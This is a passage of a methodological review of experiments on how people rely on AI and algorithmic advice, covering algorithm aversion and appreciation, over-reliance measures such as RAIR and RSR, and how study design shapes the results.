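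The fall in overriding is less certain than the rise in acceptance. Differences across the four groups were statistically significant when the advice was right (p = 0.0008) but not when it was wrong (p = 0.218). When Mishra and colleagues combined the groups by whether people saw the separate assessments, those who saw them overrode wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for those who did not, a difference that was just significant (p = 0.040).

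They report all of this openly and conclude that the extra information made the advice more persuasive without making errors easier to detect. But a meta-analyst who pooled the paper's "appropriate reliance" score with RAIR and RSR from other studies would be averaging different quantities.

### A minimal reporting record

Raees and Papangelis recommend that researchers standardize their measures. If all studies used one formula, readers could compare them directly, and researchers could not look at the data first and then choose the definition that gives the better result. But no single formula would suit every purpose, since the hospital and the researcher need different over-reliance rates.

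Researchers could instead publish the number of cases in each of the eight patterns for every experimental condition. Others can compute every measure in the first table from these counts. A meta-analyst could then apply one definition to all the studies and check whether the conclusion holds under other definitions. This would add little work for the original researchers, because anyone who has calculated RAIR and RSR has already sorted the decisions this way.

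Counts for each participant would be better still. Decisions by the same person resemble one another, so group totals don't show how precise a result is. The average of participants' RAIRs can also differ from the RAIR for the pooled cases. If one participant corrects an error in the only case that allows it and another does so in two cases of nine, the average is 61% but the pooled figure is 30%. Splitting each count by the true answer would also help when a missed disease is worse than a false alarm, since the eight patterns don't distinguish between these errors.

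Tasks with more than two possible answers need additional counts because the participant and the AI can both be wrong and still disagree. For example, the participant might say influenza and the AI dengue when the patient has a cold. Researchers must therefore record whether the participant's first and final answers each matched the advice. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used such tasks.

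Concurrent designs produce a shorter record because there is no first answer. Schoeffer and colleagues show that three published figures, the AI's accuracy, people's adherence and their final accuracy, are enough to calculate four counts in a yes-or-no task. The number of right recommendations that people accepted is half the amount by which the three percentages together exceed 100. In the invented set this is (80 + 83 + 73 − 100)/2 = 68. The other counts are then 15 wrong recommendations accepted, 12 right ones rejected and five wrong ones rejected.

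Researchers can't divide the 68 into the 50 cases in which people already agreed with the AI and the 18 in which it corrected them. A separate group working alone would show an average accuracy of 60%, but the two groups' figures are consistent with anywhere from 20 to 40 cases in which the person alone would have been wrong and the AI right. Even if nobody abandoned a right answer that the AI shared, RAIR could be anywhere from 40% to 70%. Requiring researchers to report RAIR and RSR would therefore push them towards the sequential protocol, although asking for a first answer may change how people treat the advice.

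Numerical estimates fit the eight patterns only if someone decides how close an estimate must be to count as right, and sorting them this way discards how far off each one was. Researchers need to publish the first estimate, the advice, the final estimate and the true value for every case so that others can compute the weight of advice and the change in error under any rule.

Reliance is harder to measure in open-ended work. A person who asks an AI to draft a report may keep one paragraph, rewrite another and take only the structure from a third. The draft contains no single recommendation to accept or reject, and there is often no fixed right answer to compare it with. Raees and Papangelis describe generative AI as a barely explored area that may require different measures. A study could count how many of a draft's false factual claims the person left in, but the result would cover only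 the parts of the work that someone can check.

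## The experiments that gave opposite answers

The disagreement over whether people rely on algorithms too little or too much grew out of a few experiments published between 2015 and 2021. Two groups of researchers measured whether people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's, and became known for opposite answers. Two other groups measured how people respond when the AI is wrong. All four sets of results can be true at once because the participants faced different choices.

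### Seeing a model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on whether people would bet on a statistical model or on human judgement. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played admissions officers. They used application data such as test scores, essay quality and work experience to forecast how well real MBA students had done, as a percentile of their class. A model built on the same data also made forecasts.

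The researchers varied what participants saw before choosing between their own forecasts and the model's. Some made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each, some saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, some did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for all 10 of the next students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

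In all four experiments that varied what participants saw, people who saw both sets of forecasts chose the model significantly less often than people who had never seen it perform. Yet most of those who saw both sets had watched the model win (610 of 741 people across the five experiments, or 82%). When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only those who had watched the model win, the difference remained significant in three of the four experiments.

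In the first experiment, participants would have earned an average of $1.78 by betting on the model's forecasts and $1.38 by betting on their own. The researchers then used a task that gave the model a much larger advantage, ranking US states by their number of departing airline passengers. People's errors were almost twice as large as the model's, yet seeing the model perform still made them less likely to bet on it. This happened with 410 online participants and again in a repeat with 1,036.

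Pride in one's own judgement does not fully explain this. In the last experiment, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and those of an earlier participant, and they too chose the model less often after seeing it perform. Self-confidence also mattered. In an experiment where all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, fewer chose the model when a forecast within 20 percentiles was enough to earn the bonus. The easier target raised their confidence in themselves but did not change their confidence in the model.

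Some loss of confidence in the model was justified. In the first experiment, the control group guessed that the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time. People who had seen both sets of forecasts guessed 37%. Average earnings imply that the true rate was about 18%, so seeing the forecasts had made their expectations more accurate. The same people guessed 32% for themselves, but the true rate for participants was about 14%. On average, they still believed the model was more accurate than they were. Yet across the experiments, most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human.

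In the airline data, participants in every group thought the model more likely than themselves to make a perfect forecast. This does not support the idea that people bet on humans because they think only a human can get a forecast exactly right. Among those who held that belief about the model in the large repeat, 63% chose the model if they had not seen it perform and 55% if they had. People who remember only the term "algorithm aversion" from the paper can easily forget that more than half of this subgroup still chose the model after seeing its mistakes.

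Whether people can adjust a model's forecasts also affects whether they choose to use it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), asked 288 people to forecast school students' results on a mathematics test and told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they could not change the model's forecasts, 32% chose to use it. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and those who chose the model then moved its forecasts by less than five percentiles on average.

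Another group in that experiment received the model's forecasts as advice and could use them however they liked. Their final forecasts differed from the model's by about eight percentiles. The difference was 19 percentiles in the group who had to choose between relying on the model entirely and not using it at all, and who made their own forecasts without seeing the model's. People from the same pool therefore made considerable use of the model as an adviser, though they mostly refused to let it replace their own forecasts.

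### The same advice under two labels

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) compared an algorithm with other people as a source of advice. They asked 202 participants to estimate a person's weight from a photograph, showed them advice of 163 pounds, and let them revise their estimates. The true weight was 164 pounds. Some participants read that the advice was the average estimate from a past experiment, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from such estimates. Both descriptions were true, because averaging is a simple algorithm.

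The weight of advice averaged 0.45 under the algorithm label and 0.30 under the human one. The gap was similar when 215 people forecast songs' positions in the music charts (0.37 against 0.21), and when 286 people predicted how someone would judge a potential romantic partner (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the dating experiment. On average, the researchers expected participants to give the algorithm's advice less weight than human advice.

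The advice in these experiments was the same under either label, so better advice cannot explain the difference. But participants may have used the label to guess how good the advice was. In another version of the photograph task, with 154 participants, the human adviser was a single fellow participant, and 75% of those who could choose an adviser picked the algorithm. Even someone with no general preference for algorithms might reasonably expect one to be more accurate than a single stranger.

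The preference was weaker when the alternative was the participant's own judgement. Logg and colleagues gave 403 people the airline task from the 2015 experiments, with no information about anyone's past performance, and asked whose estimate should determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the model, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. People were about equally confident in the model in both cases, but more confident in themselves than in another participant.

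Experts were the other exception. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online workers with 70 professionals in US national security. Both groups did the photograph task and forecast whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, whether a Western government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack that year, and whether the United Kingdom would formally begin to leave the European Union by July 2017. The online workers gave more weight to advice when it was labelled as algorithmic, while the professionals gave little weight to advice of either kind.

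Logg and colleagues conclude that this hurt the experts' accuracy, because lay people who received algorithmic advice made better forecasts than experts who did. That conclusion depends on only three events, and the advice was poor for one of them. It put the chance of sanctions at 12%, and a government imposed them two days before the deadline. Across the three events, the advice averaged 0.68 on the researchers' scoring rule, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.5. The experiment shows that these professionals discounted advice, but it is weak evidence that giving advice more weight would generally have made their forecasts more accurate.

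### Following wrong recommendations

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, looked directly at cases where the AI was wrong, whereas the experiments on aversion and appreciation did not test whether people could tell an algorithm's good recommendations from its bad ones. Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Otherwise, it overlooked that ingredient and recommended replacing another.

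On the questions that the AI got wrong, people working without it chose the right ingredient 49% of the time. When participants saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 8% of their answers were right and 64% followed the wrong recommendation. People might have made some of those mistakes without the AI, but that can't explain the fall from 49% to 8%, because everyone answered the same questions.

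Buçinca and colleagues then tried cognitive forcing, which means designing software so that people have to think before they accept a recommendation. Some participants made their own decision first, as in a sequential protocol. Others waited 30 seconds for the advice or had to click a button to see it. When the advice was wrong, people across these designs followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. This was clearly better than with ordinary explanations but still much worse than with no AI in those cases.

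Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, as participants found the right ingredient in 57% of cases with it and 56% without it. They caught more of the AI's mistakes but seem to have made less use of its correct answers. Since a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, the averages imply that accuracy when the advice was right fell from about 72% to 67%. Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex, and when the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least.

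Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. The stricter measure required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. On that measure, accuracy when the advice was wrong rose from 2% to 11% among these people and from 3% to 6% among the rest, and only the first increase was significant. But on finding the right ingredient, the first group gained 21 percentage points and the second gained 17, and both gains were significant. The researchers analyzed the two groups separately, so the evidence that one benefited more than the other is weak.

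Every participant who had the AI's help in this experiment could also see an explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations reduced or increased over-reliance. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared AI help with and without explanations. The researchers recruited 1,626 crowdworkers, who either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered the law school admission questions that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed. They selected cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people alone, at 84% for the reviews and 65% for the law questions.

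Everyone with AI help saw the AI's recommendation and stated confidence alongside the task. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an answer to a law question. After every case, participants learned whether they were right. They earned more for each correct answer, and those working on reviews received an extra bonus for accuracy above 90%, a level they could not reach by copying the AI.

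On the beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the AI alone and 82% for people alone. People who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different. In the other tasks too, people with AI help did better than either people or the AI alone, and explanations did not reliably improve accuracy. Explanations that experts had written for the beer reviews worked no better than the AI's own.

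Although average accuracy stayed flat, explaining the AI's answer on the beer reviews and law questions made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, explanations made people 5% more accurate when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes in that set and learned to discount its advice. The AI made only eight mistakes in each set of reviews and seven on the law questions, so a few unusual cases could have affected these results.

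Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the case for the AI's second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in these cases, but their accuracy did not improve significantly, which can happen when people doubt a recommendation but can't find a better answer.

### The experiments compared

| Experiments | What was compared | Had participants seen errors? | Form of the choice | Was the advice better than the participant? | Result |
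|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2015, first four | Model against oneself | Varied by group, except in one experiment where all had | All-or-nothing | Yes | People chose the model less after seeing it perform |
| The same paper, last experiment | Model against another participant | Varied by group | All-or-nothing | Model better than the other participant | Same |
| Dietvorst and colleagues, 2018 | Model against oneself, with and without the right to adjust it | No, but they knew the average error | All-or-nothing, adjustable, or free use | Yes | 32% chose a fixed model, 73% to 76% one they could change |
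| Logg and colleagues, labels | Same advice from an algorithm or from people | No | Graded | Yes for the photograph, where advice was nearly perfect; not tested for dating | More weight to the algorithm |
| The same paper, airline task | Model against another participant or oneself | No | All-or-nothing | Yes, going by the 2015 data | 88% and 66% chose the model |
| The same paper, experts | Same advice under two labels, experts and lay people | No | Graded | Mixed | Experts gave little weight to either |
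| Buçinca and colleagues | Wrong advice with explanations, with cognitive forcing, and no advice | No feedback described | Case by case | On average yes, but not in the cases of wrong advice | Forcing cut the following of wrong advice from 64% to 48% |
| Bansal and colleagues | Right and wrong advice, with and without explanations | Yes, after every case | Case by case | About equal | Explanations had opposite effects on right and wrong advice in two tasks, with no net gain |

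The best-known conflict, between the 2015 paper on aversion and the 2019 paper on appreciation, mostly disappears when we consider whether participants had seen the algorithm perform. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people turned away from a model after seeing it perform, while Logg and colleagues (2019) never showed participants how the algorithm had performed. Logg and colleagues also point out that the control groups in the 2015 experiments either preferred the model or were evenly split, and they object to later papers that cite those experiments as proof of a general distrust of algorithms.

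One pair of results does disagree. In both papers, online participants with no information about past performance chose between their own estimate and the model's on the airline task. Logg and colleagues describe the original participants as indifferent, whereas 66% of their own participants chose the model. The original control group had 105 people, so a share near 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Chance could explain part of the gap, as could changes in people's experience of algorithms between the two studies. Neither result shows that people in this situation generally avoid the model.

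The findings of Bansal and colleagues also don't necessarily contradict those on aversion. Their participants saw the AI make mistakes and still benefited from its help, but they could reject one recommendation and accept the next, while Dietvorst and colleagues required participants to commit to one source. Some of Bansal and colleagues' participants did turn away from the AI. In a sample of their written comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored it, compared with 11% of those who answered law questions, where the AI more often provided knowledge they lacked. No participant could choose a human adviser, so we can't tell from this study whether they would have treated a person's mistakes more leniently.

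The same gap limits what the meal experiment can show about AI in particular. People followed the AI's wrong advice 64% of the time, but they might have followed a dietitian's wrong advice just as often. Researchers can measure over-reliance if they know the right answers, but to show that people defer more to an AI than to a person, they need a human adviser who gives the same advice.

Buçinca and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues do report opposite results on synergy. People with AI help did worse than the AI alone on Buçinca and colleagues' meal task, but better than the AI alone on all three of Bansal and colleagues' tasks. This is to be expected given how accurate the participants were without help. On the meal task, people alone found the right ingredient 42% of the time, far below the AI's 75%, so they had fewer chances to correct it. Bansal and colleagues had deliberately matched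 the AI's accuracy to that of their participants.

### Preferring an algorithm and still using it too little

Aversion and appreciation describe how people treat an algorithm compared with a person, not whether they rely on it too little or too much. Someone can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still use it too little, as a further experiment by Logg and colleagues shows.

In one experiment, 671 people received advice on an estimation task and were told where it came from. Some received the estimate of one person picked at random from 314, and others received an algorithm's estimate based on all 314. Participants showed algorithm appreciation, giving the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the single person's a weight of 0.24.

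When two people are about equally good at a task, averaging their estimates is usually the most accurate policy, so participants should have given the other person's estimate a weight of 0.5. The algorithm's advice was an average of 314 estimates, which is so much better than one person's guess that they should have given it a weight close to 1. Participants trusted the algorithm more than the person, but the weight they gave it was about 0.66 too low, compared with about 0.26 too low for the person.

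People can also trust software less than they trust a colleague and still rely on it too much. A loan officer might accept 90% of a colleague's wrong suggestions and 60% of the software's. This would count as algorithm aversion in a study of preferences, but the officer still accepts most of the software's mistakes. If the bank responded by encouraging its staff to trust the software, it would make this problem worse, even though the same encouragement would have helped the participants who gave an average of 314 estimates only a third of the weight it deserved.

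## How study design changes the result

The experiments on aversion, appreciation and over-reliance differed in task, payment and form of choice all at once, so comparing them can suggest why their results conflict but can't establish the reason. A more direct test is to keep the task and the AI the same and change only the method. A few researchers have done this, and others have examined which conclusions a given method can support.

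### Long series of cases

Participants in reliance experiments usually work through many cases in one sitting. Bansal and colleagues used 50 reviews, and Buçinca and colleagues used 26 meals. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, suspected that long series make people careless. If so, researchers may be causing some of the over-reliance they report, since many people who use AI at work don't make 50 similar decisions in a row.

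Participants read 50 short biographies and picked each person's occupation from five options. A prediction from a simple statistical model appeared above each text, and some participants also saw which words had influenced it. One group did all the cases in a single session, while another did them in ten sessions of five, at least an hour apart, through links on their phones. Each block of five contained one wrong prediction, and the blocks came in random order, so later cases were no harder on average than earlier ones.

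Zhang and colleagues analyzed the answers of 47 people. According to their regression, over-reliance in the single-session group rose from about 47% in the first block to about 60% in the last, while the time per case fell from about 24 seconds to about 10. In the multiple-session group, which worked through the series in short sessions, over-reliance rose just as fast among people who saw explanations and fell slightly among those who did not. Some participants complained about the number of sessions, so the short sessions may have been as tiresome as the long one. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether long series cause the increase or whether people come to trust an AI as they use it, which would also happen at work.

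The regression also shows significantly more over-reliance with multiple sessions, but this result is doubtful. The regression treats each group's average in each block as a separate observation, although the same dozen or so people produced all ten of a group's averages. If one group happened to include more trusting people, all ten of its averages would be higher, and the regression would count them as ten separate pieces of evidence. When the researchers compared individual participants instead, the difference was not significant (p = 0.208). The evidence for the rise over the series is stronger because it compares the same people early and late.

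Even so, the trend is modest. At the estimated rate, a study that stopped after 20 cases would have found over-reliance of about 49%, compared with 53% over all 50. A difference in the number of cases could therefore explain a small gap in over-reliance between two studies, but not a large one. Researchers can check for the trend with little extra work by spreading the AI's mistakes evenly across the series and reporting early and late cases separately.

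### Asking for a first decision

Buçinca and colleagues tested designs meant to make people think before accepting AI advice, including one that asked people to make their own decision before seeing the advice. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found that deciding first increased over-reliance.

Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. For each of 15 second-year students, they saw grades, exams passed, family background and tuition debt, and predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI was right about 11 of the students and wrong about four. Some participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, and others saw the AI's straight away. Within each of these groups, about half also saw the three features that best supported the AI's prediction.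 Everyone received £3 regardless of accuracy, and nobody learned how well they had done until the end.

Among the 298 people who completed the study, those who decided first accepted wrong predictions more often. Their odds of doing so were about 1.6 times as high (log-odds coefficient 0.46, p = 0.001). The published averages imply that participants overall accepted about half of the wrong predictions, so the effect is roughly the difference between 45% and 56%. Explanations had no significant effect on over-reliance under either protocol.

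Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked on a first answer were more open to the AI's view. They also point out that indifference would probably have had the opposite effect. Participants who wanted to finish quickly could accept the prediction at once in the concurrent protocol, and could keep their first answer in the sequential one. The evidence is still narrow, because over-reliance was measured on the same four students for every participant, and four AI mistakes are too few to show that the protocol would have the same effect on other mistakes.

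Earlier comparisons do not resolve the conflict. Spillner and colleagues cite a study by Fogliato and colleagues (2022) in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they gave their own reading first. They also cite Green and Chen (2019), whose participants performed better when they decided first than when they saw a prediction and an explanation straight away. Agreeing more often can improve performance if the AI is more accurate than the person, so better performance does not prove that over-reliance fell.

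The tasks also differed in how much people needed the AI. On the meal task, the AI was far more accurate than people alone. On the student task, people's first answers were right 67% of the time and the AI was right 73% of the time. This difference might explain why making a first decision had opposite effects, but so might the stakes, the type of participant or the explanations. None of these experiments varied all of these factors. RAIR and RSR require a first answer, so if Spillner and colleagues' result holds more widely, they will be measured on people who are easier to sway than users of software that shows its recommendation immediately.

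The protocol also changed how explanations affected the trust that participants reported on a five-point scale. In the sequential protocol, where participants decided before seeing the prediction, average trust was 3.34 with explanations and 3.20 without. In the concurrent protocol, where they saw the prediction straight away, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. Researchers who each used only one of these protocols might have reached opposite conclusions about whether explanations raise or lower trust.

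This interaction was significant (p < 0.01) in a model that adjusted for how well participants thought they knew the subject. The raw averages are less convincing, with an interaction of 0.30 points and a standard error of about 0.15. The interaction was also in ratings, which correlated only weakly (0.25) with how often people agreed with the AI. For example, participants who felt they knew the subject well reported more trust but did not rely on the AI significantly more.

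### Stated preference and actual use

Much of the research on aversion and appreciation asks people which adviser they would choose, often in an imagined situation. Logg and Schlund (2024) argue that this helps explain the conflicting results, because people respond differently to algorithms when they answer a hypothetical question than when they make a real judgement.

In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) compared the advice people said they preferred with the advice they used in two studies of geopolitical forecasting. People said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics. In the second study, they preferred advice that combined the two sources, whatever the subject. None of these preferences affected how persuasive the advice was. When deciding whether to revise a forecast, people responded mainly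 to how far the advice was from their own view and how confident the adviser was relative to them.

People also used good advice too little, whatever its source. In *Effects of Hybridization on Trust in Forecasting Advice*, Himmelstein (2022) reports that people in three earlier studies revised their forecasts only about half the time, although the advice pooled many people's judgements and would have improved accuracy on average. A survey that found a strong preference for human advice would have missed this underuse.

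People who receive advice they did not ask for may pay little attention to where it came from. *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025) describes two experiments in which participants instead chose an adviser before seeing any advice. Participants mostly chose a combined human and algorithmic source when they could, but they revised their forecasts no differently whichever source they chose, and having the combined source available did not make them more accurate. When advice carried a fee, they asked for it more selectively and gained more accuracy from it. Participants who picked different sources may have differed in other ways, so the comparison between sources is weaker evidence than random assignment would give. Still, a bank that asked its loan officers whether they would rather consult software or a colleague would probably learn little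 about how they would treat the software's recommendations.

A few words of description can also change stated preferences. In preliminary results from *Do People Like Algorithms?* (Sunstein and Reisch, 2023), people with no information about either were about evenly divided between a human and an algorithm. A very brief account of the data behind the algorithm produced a large shift in its favour.

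*Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) varied the description more systematically. In one of its three experiments, 211 people imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income with help from either a human expert or an algorithm. Each option offered a profit of 3% or 21%, and either left the final decision to the participant or took it away. On a scale from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm), the average choice was 3.75, which was not significantly different from the midpoint of 4. Across all three experiments, with 841 people in total, both the benefits and the degree of control influenced preferences. A study that compared a human adviser with an algorithm that made the final decision could therefore find "algorithm aversion" when participants only wanted to keep control.

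These were still imagined choices. *Hypothetical nudges provide directional but noisy estimates of real behavior change* (2025) compared hypothetical scenarios with five field studies of attempts to change behaviour. The scenarios roughly indicated the direction of real effects but were unreliable guides to their size. The study was not about AI advice. If its conclusion applies here, scenarios can help researchers choose which features to test in real decisions, but can't replace those tests.

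Differences in method may even explain why outcome feedback seemed to push people towards algorithms in some forecasting studies and away from them in others. In *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, Harvey and De Baets (2025) note that one group of studies asked people for a preference, while the other measured how people took advice. In *An integrative perspective on algorithm aversion and appreciation in decision-making*, Jussupow, Benbasat and Heinzl (2024) recommend also distinguishing whether people are evaluating an algorithm, a human adviser, their own judgement or some combination. This distinction mattered in the airline experiment by Logg and colleagues, where people chose the model less often over their own judgement than over another participant's.

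### What participants need to know

A researcher who knows the right answers can count how often people follow wrong advice. Saying that people followed it too often, or that a bias led them to, is a stronger claim. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can make this claim only if the experiment gave participants enough information to work out the best response. Following the advice may have been reasonable given what participants knew, just as carrying an umbrella is reasonable when the forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, even if the day stays dry.

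In their framework, participants must know what is uncertain, which actions are available and how each outcome will be scored. They also need to know how the information they see relates to the truth. An ideal participant uses this to calculate the probability q of each possible state of the world, and then picks the action a with the highest expected score:

expected score of a = sum over all states of (q of the state × score for a in that state)

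Hullman and colleagues imagine a study in which an AI predicts whether flights will be delayed and participants decide whether to book. Suppose participants book 70% of the flights that the AI predicts will be on time. A researcher needs both the probabilities and the scores to tell whether that is too many.

The average result of each choice, shown in the table, depends on how often such flights turn out to be delayed and on the payment rule. Hullman and colleagues give two rules. Under the equal-cost rule, participants lose $0.50 whenever they book a delayed flight or pass up a punctual one. Under the unequal rule, participants who book a flight gain $0.50 if it is punctual and lose $1 if it is delayed. Those who pass it up lose $0.50 if it is punctual and gain $0.80 if it is delayed.

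| Chance of delay after an "on time" prediction | Equal costs, book | Equal costs, don't book | Unequal costs, book | Unequal costs, don't book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$0.10 | −$0.40 | +$0.20 | −$0.24 |
| 40% | −$0.20 | −$0.30 | −$0.10 | +$0.02 |
| 60% | −$0.30 | −$0.20 | −$0.40 | +$0.28 |

If nothing else distinguishes the flights, participants should book all of them when the chance of delay is 20% and none when it is 60%. At 40%, they should book all of them under the equal-cost rule and none under the unequal one. A booking rate of 70% can therefore be too low or too high. Participants who know neither the chance of delay nor the payments can only guess what counts as a good decision, so the researcher has no basis for calling their guess a bias.

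Participants who know only the AI's overall accuracy may not be able to tell whether to heed its warnings. For example, an AI might predict that 80 flights will be on time and be right about 72 of them, and predict that 20 will be delayed and be right about eight. It is 80% accurate, but most of its delay warnings are false, so under the equal-cost rule participants should book those flights anyway. Another AI might predict that 50 flights will be on time and 50 will be delayed, and be right about 40 of each. It is also 80% accurate, but participants should heed its warnings.

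The argument limits what researchers can say about people's reasoning, but they can still count errors. If participants can't tell the second AI's right predictions from its wrong ones, their best policy is to follow them all. They will then accept every mistake, so their over-reliance rate, measured as the share of wrong advice they follow, will be 100%. A hospital in this position would still need to know how many mistakes get through, but training its staff to be more sceptical would not help, because they were already making the best use of the information available.

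When participants do have enough information, researchers can look for the source of their errors. In the flight study, participants might misjudge how common delays are, misread the display, or combine the two pieces of information badly. They might also choose an action that does not fit their own beliefs. Or they might misunderstand the instructions, which could look like any of these errors.

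Hullman and colleagues applied their standard to 46 experiments from conferences held between 2018 and 2021, drawn from a survey by Lai, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*. The standard was relevant to 39 experiments, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only seven gave participants enough information in every condition, and another three did so in some conditions. Four did not report enough detail to judge, and the remaining 25 fell short. Fourteen paid everyone a flat fee, and only seven analyzed decisions with the scoring rule used to pay participants.

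Two of the researchers divided the 46 studies between them and discussed only the difficult ones, so there is no measure of how often they would have agreed. Someone else might classify a few studies differently. But even if all four unclear studies met the standard, a majority of the 39 would pass only if at least six of the 25 failures were also misclassified.

Researchers could reply that participants already have relevant knowledge, since most people have some idea of what delays a flight. Hullman and colleagues answer that the study then partly measures how well people's beliefs happen to match the researchers' data. The argument from prior knowledge is more convincing when participants are experts. A radiologist who has read thousands of scans has a fair idea of how common fractures are, but a crowdworker may have little idea how many Portuguese students drop out. One solution, used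 by Guo and colleagues, is to record each person's own prediction and treat the decision as a choice between that prediction and the AI's.

Another reply is that stating an AI's accuracy and the exact consequences of each error makes an experiment less realistic, because people at work seldom know them. But people at work have goals of their own, whereas participants without a stated goal have to guess what the researcher wants. If they guess differently, their behaviour will vary for reasons unrelated to how they judge advice. Studying how people use an AI whose accuracy they haven't been told is still worthwhile, because many people will use one. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomized experiment can show whether such an AI makes decisions more accurate, and object only when researchers go on to call the decisions biased.

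The ideal participant in this standard is a benchmark for measuring how much people lose, whatever method they use to decide. Using this benchmark does not require assuming that people are perfectly rational.

An experiment can give participants full information and still not be useful. Hullman and colleagues imagine a study of election forecasts that pays participants when their assigned candidate wins a simulated election, and asks whether they would vote. Their votes do not affect the simulation. If the researchers explained this and charged a small fee for voting, the best answer would clearly be never to vote. The study would then show only who had understood the instructions and nothing about political participation.

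### Tasks, participants and realism

Zhang and colleagues list seven studies that found over-reliance. Three asked people to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and two asked whether a text was positive or negative. The other tasks included judging loan risks, spotting fake reviews and predicting the type of forest on a piece of land. Participants completed between 20 and 50 cases. Over-reliance therefore appeared under fairly varied conditions, but convenience heavily influenced which tasks researchers chose.

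Spillner and colleagues summarize a survey by Lai and colleagues, who link the uneven coverage of subject areas to the availability of suitable datasets. Lai and colleagues found little research on professional tasks in human resources, although employers are likely to use automated decisions there. They also advise researchers to consider the stakes, what participants know about the subject, and how much people and the AI differ in accuracy. If the AI is far more accurate than people, always following it is close to the best policy, so researchers can learn little from the experiment about whether people can tell good advice from bad.

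In *Do People Appropriately Rely on AI-Advice?*, Raees, Khan and colleagues (2026) reviewed the tasks in recent studies and argue that the field has largely neglected realistic decisions. They also conclude that engaging with advice is valuable but has a drawback, which fits with participants' complaints that the forcing designs of Buçinca and colleagues were complex.

Making an experiment more realistic in one respect can make it less realistic in another. Spillner and colleagues chose a plausible workplace decision, but simple models were more than 95% accurate on their data, so they simulated a weaker AI to match their participants. Lai and colleagues warn that simulated systems may not make realistic errors. Zhang and colleagues used a working model, but their task, sorting biographies into five occupations, is easier and less consequential than hiring someone.

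### Integrative experiment design

Because studies differ in so many ways, one more experiment seldom shows which difference matters. Almaatouq, Griffiths and colleagues (2024) propose in *Beyond Playing 20 Questions with Nature* that researchers plan many experiments together. Researchers would define the space of possible experiments, run a sample of them, and test whether a theory can predict the results of experiments they have not yet run.

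For reliance on AI advice, a simple version of the space might look like this.

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Protocol | sequential, concurrent |
| Explanation | shown, not shown |
| AI's accuracy | 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% |
| Participants' accuracy alone | 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% |
| Number of cases | 10, 20, 50 |
| Payment | flat, by accuracy |
| AI's accuracy stated | yes, no |
| Outcome feedback | yes, no |

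These values make 1,536 combinations. Researchers could pick 100 at random, run an experiment on each with the same software and measures, fit a model to 80 of the results, and use it to predict the other 20. One possible model is that deciding first reduces over-reliance when the AI is much better than the person and increases it when the two are closely matched. That would fit the results of both the meal task and the student task, but so would many other explanations, and only testing new predictions can distinguish them. If the model predicted poorly for some types of combinations, the researchers would run more experiments on those.

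A meta-analysis can also relate results to study features, but it has to use existing studies. When task and type of participant vary together across those studies, their effects are hard to separate. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by running new studies that sample combinations of these features.

With 50 people in each experiment, the full space would require 76,800 participants and the sample of 100 experiments would require 5,000. At the £3 per participant that Spillner and colleagues paid, the sample would cost £15,000 before platform fees. Researchers could afford that with crowdworkers, but few hospitals could supply 5,000 radiologists. Sampling also makes rare effects easy to miss. An effect that requires one particular combination of three two-option choices would appear in only about 12 of the 100 experiments.

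The problem of choosing dimensions is harder to solve with money, because the method can't detect the influence of a feature that nobody varied. In Bansal and colleagues' study, explanations helped participants catch the AI's mistakes on book reviews but not on beer reviews, yet both tasks would have the same values on every dimension in the table above. Conventional experiments have this problem too, since each one fixes all these features without listing them. An explicit list at least lets other researchers see what is missing and add it when predictions fail.

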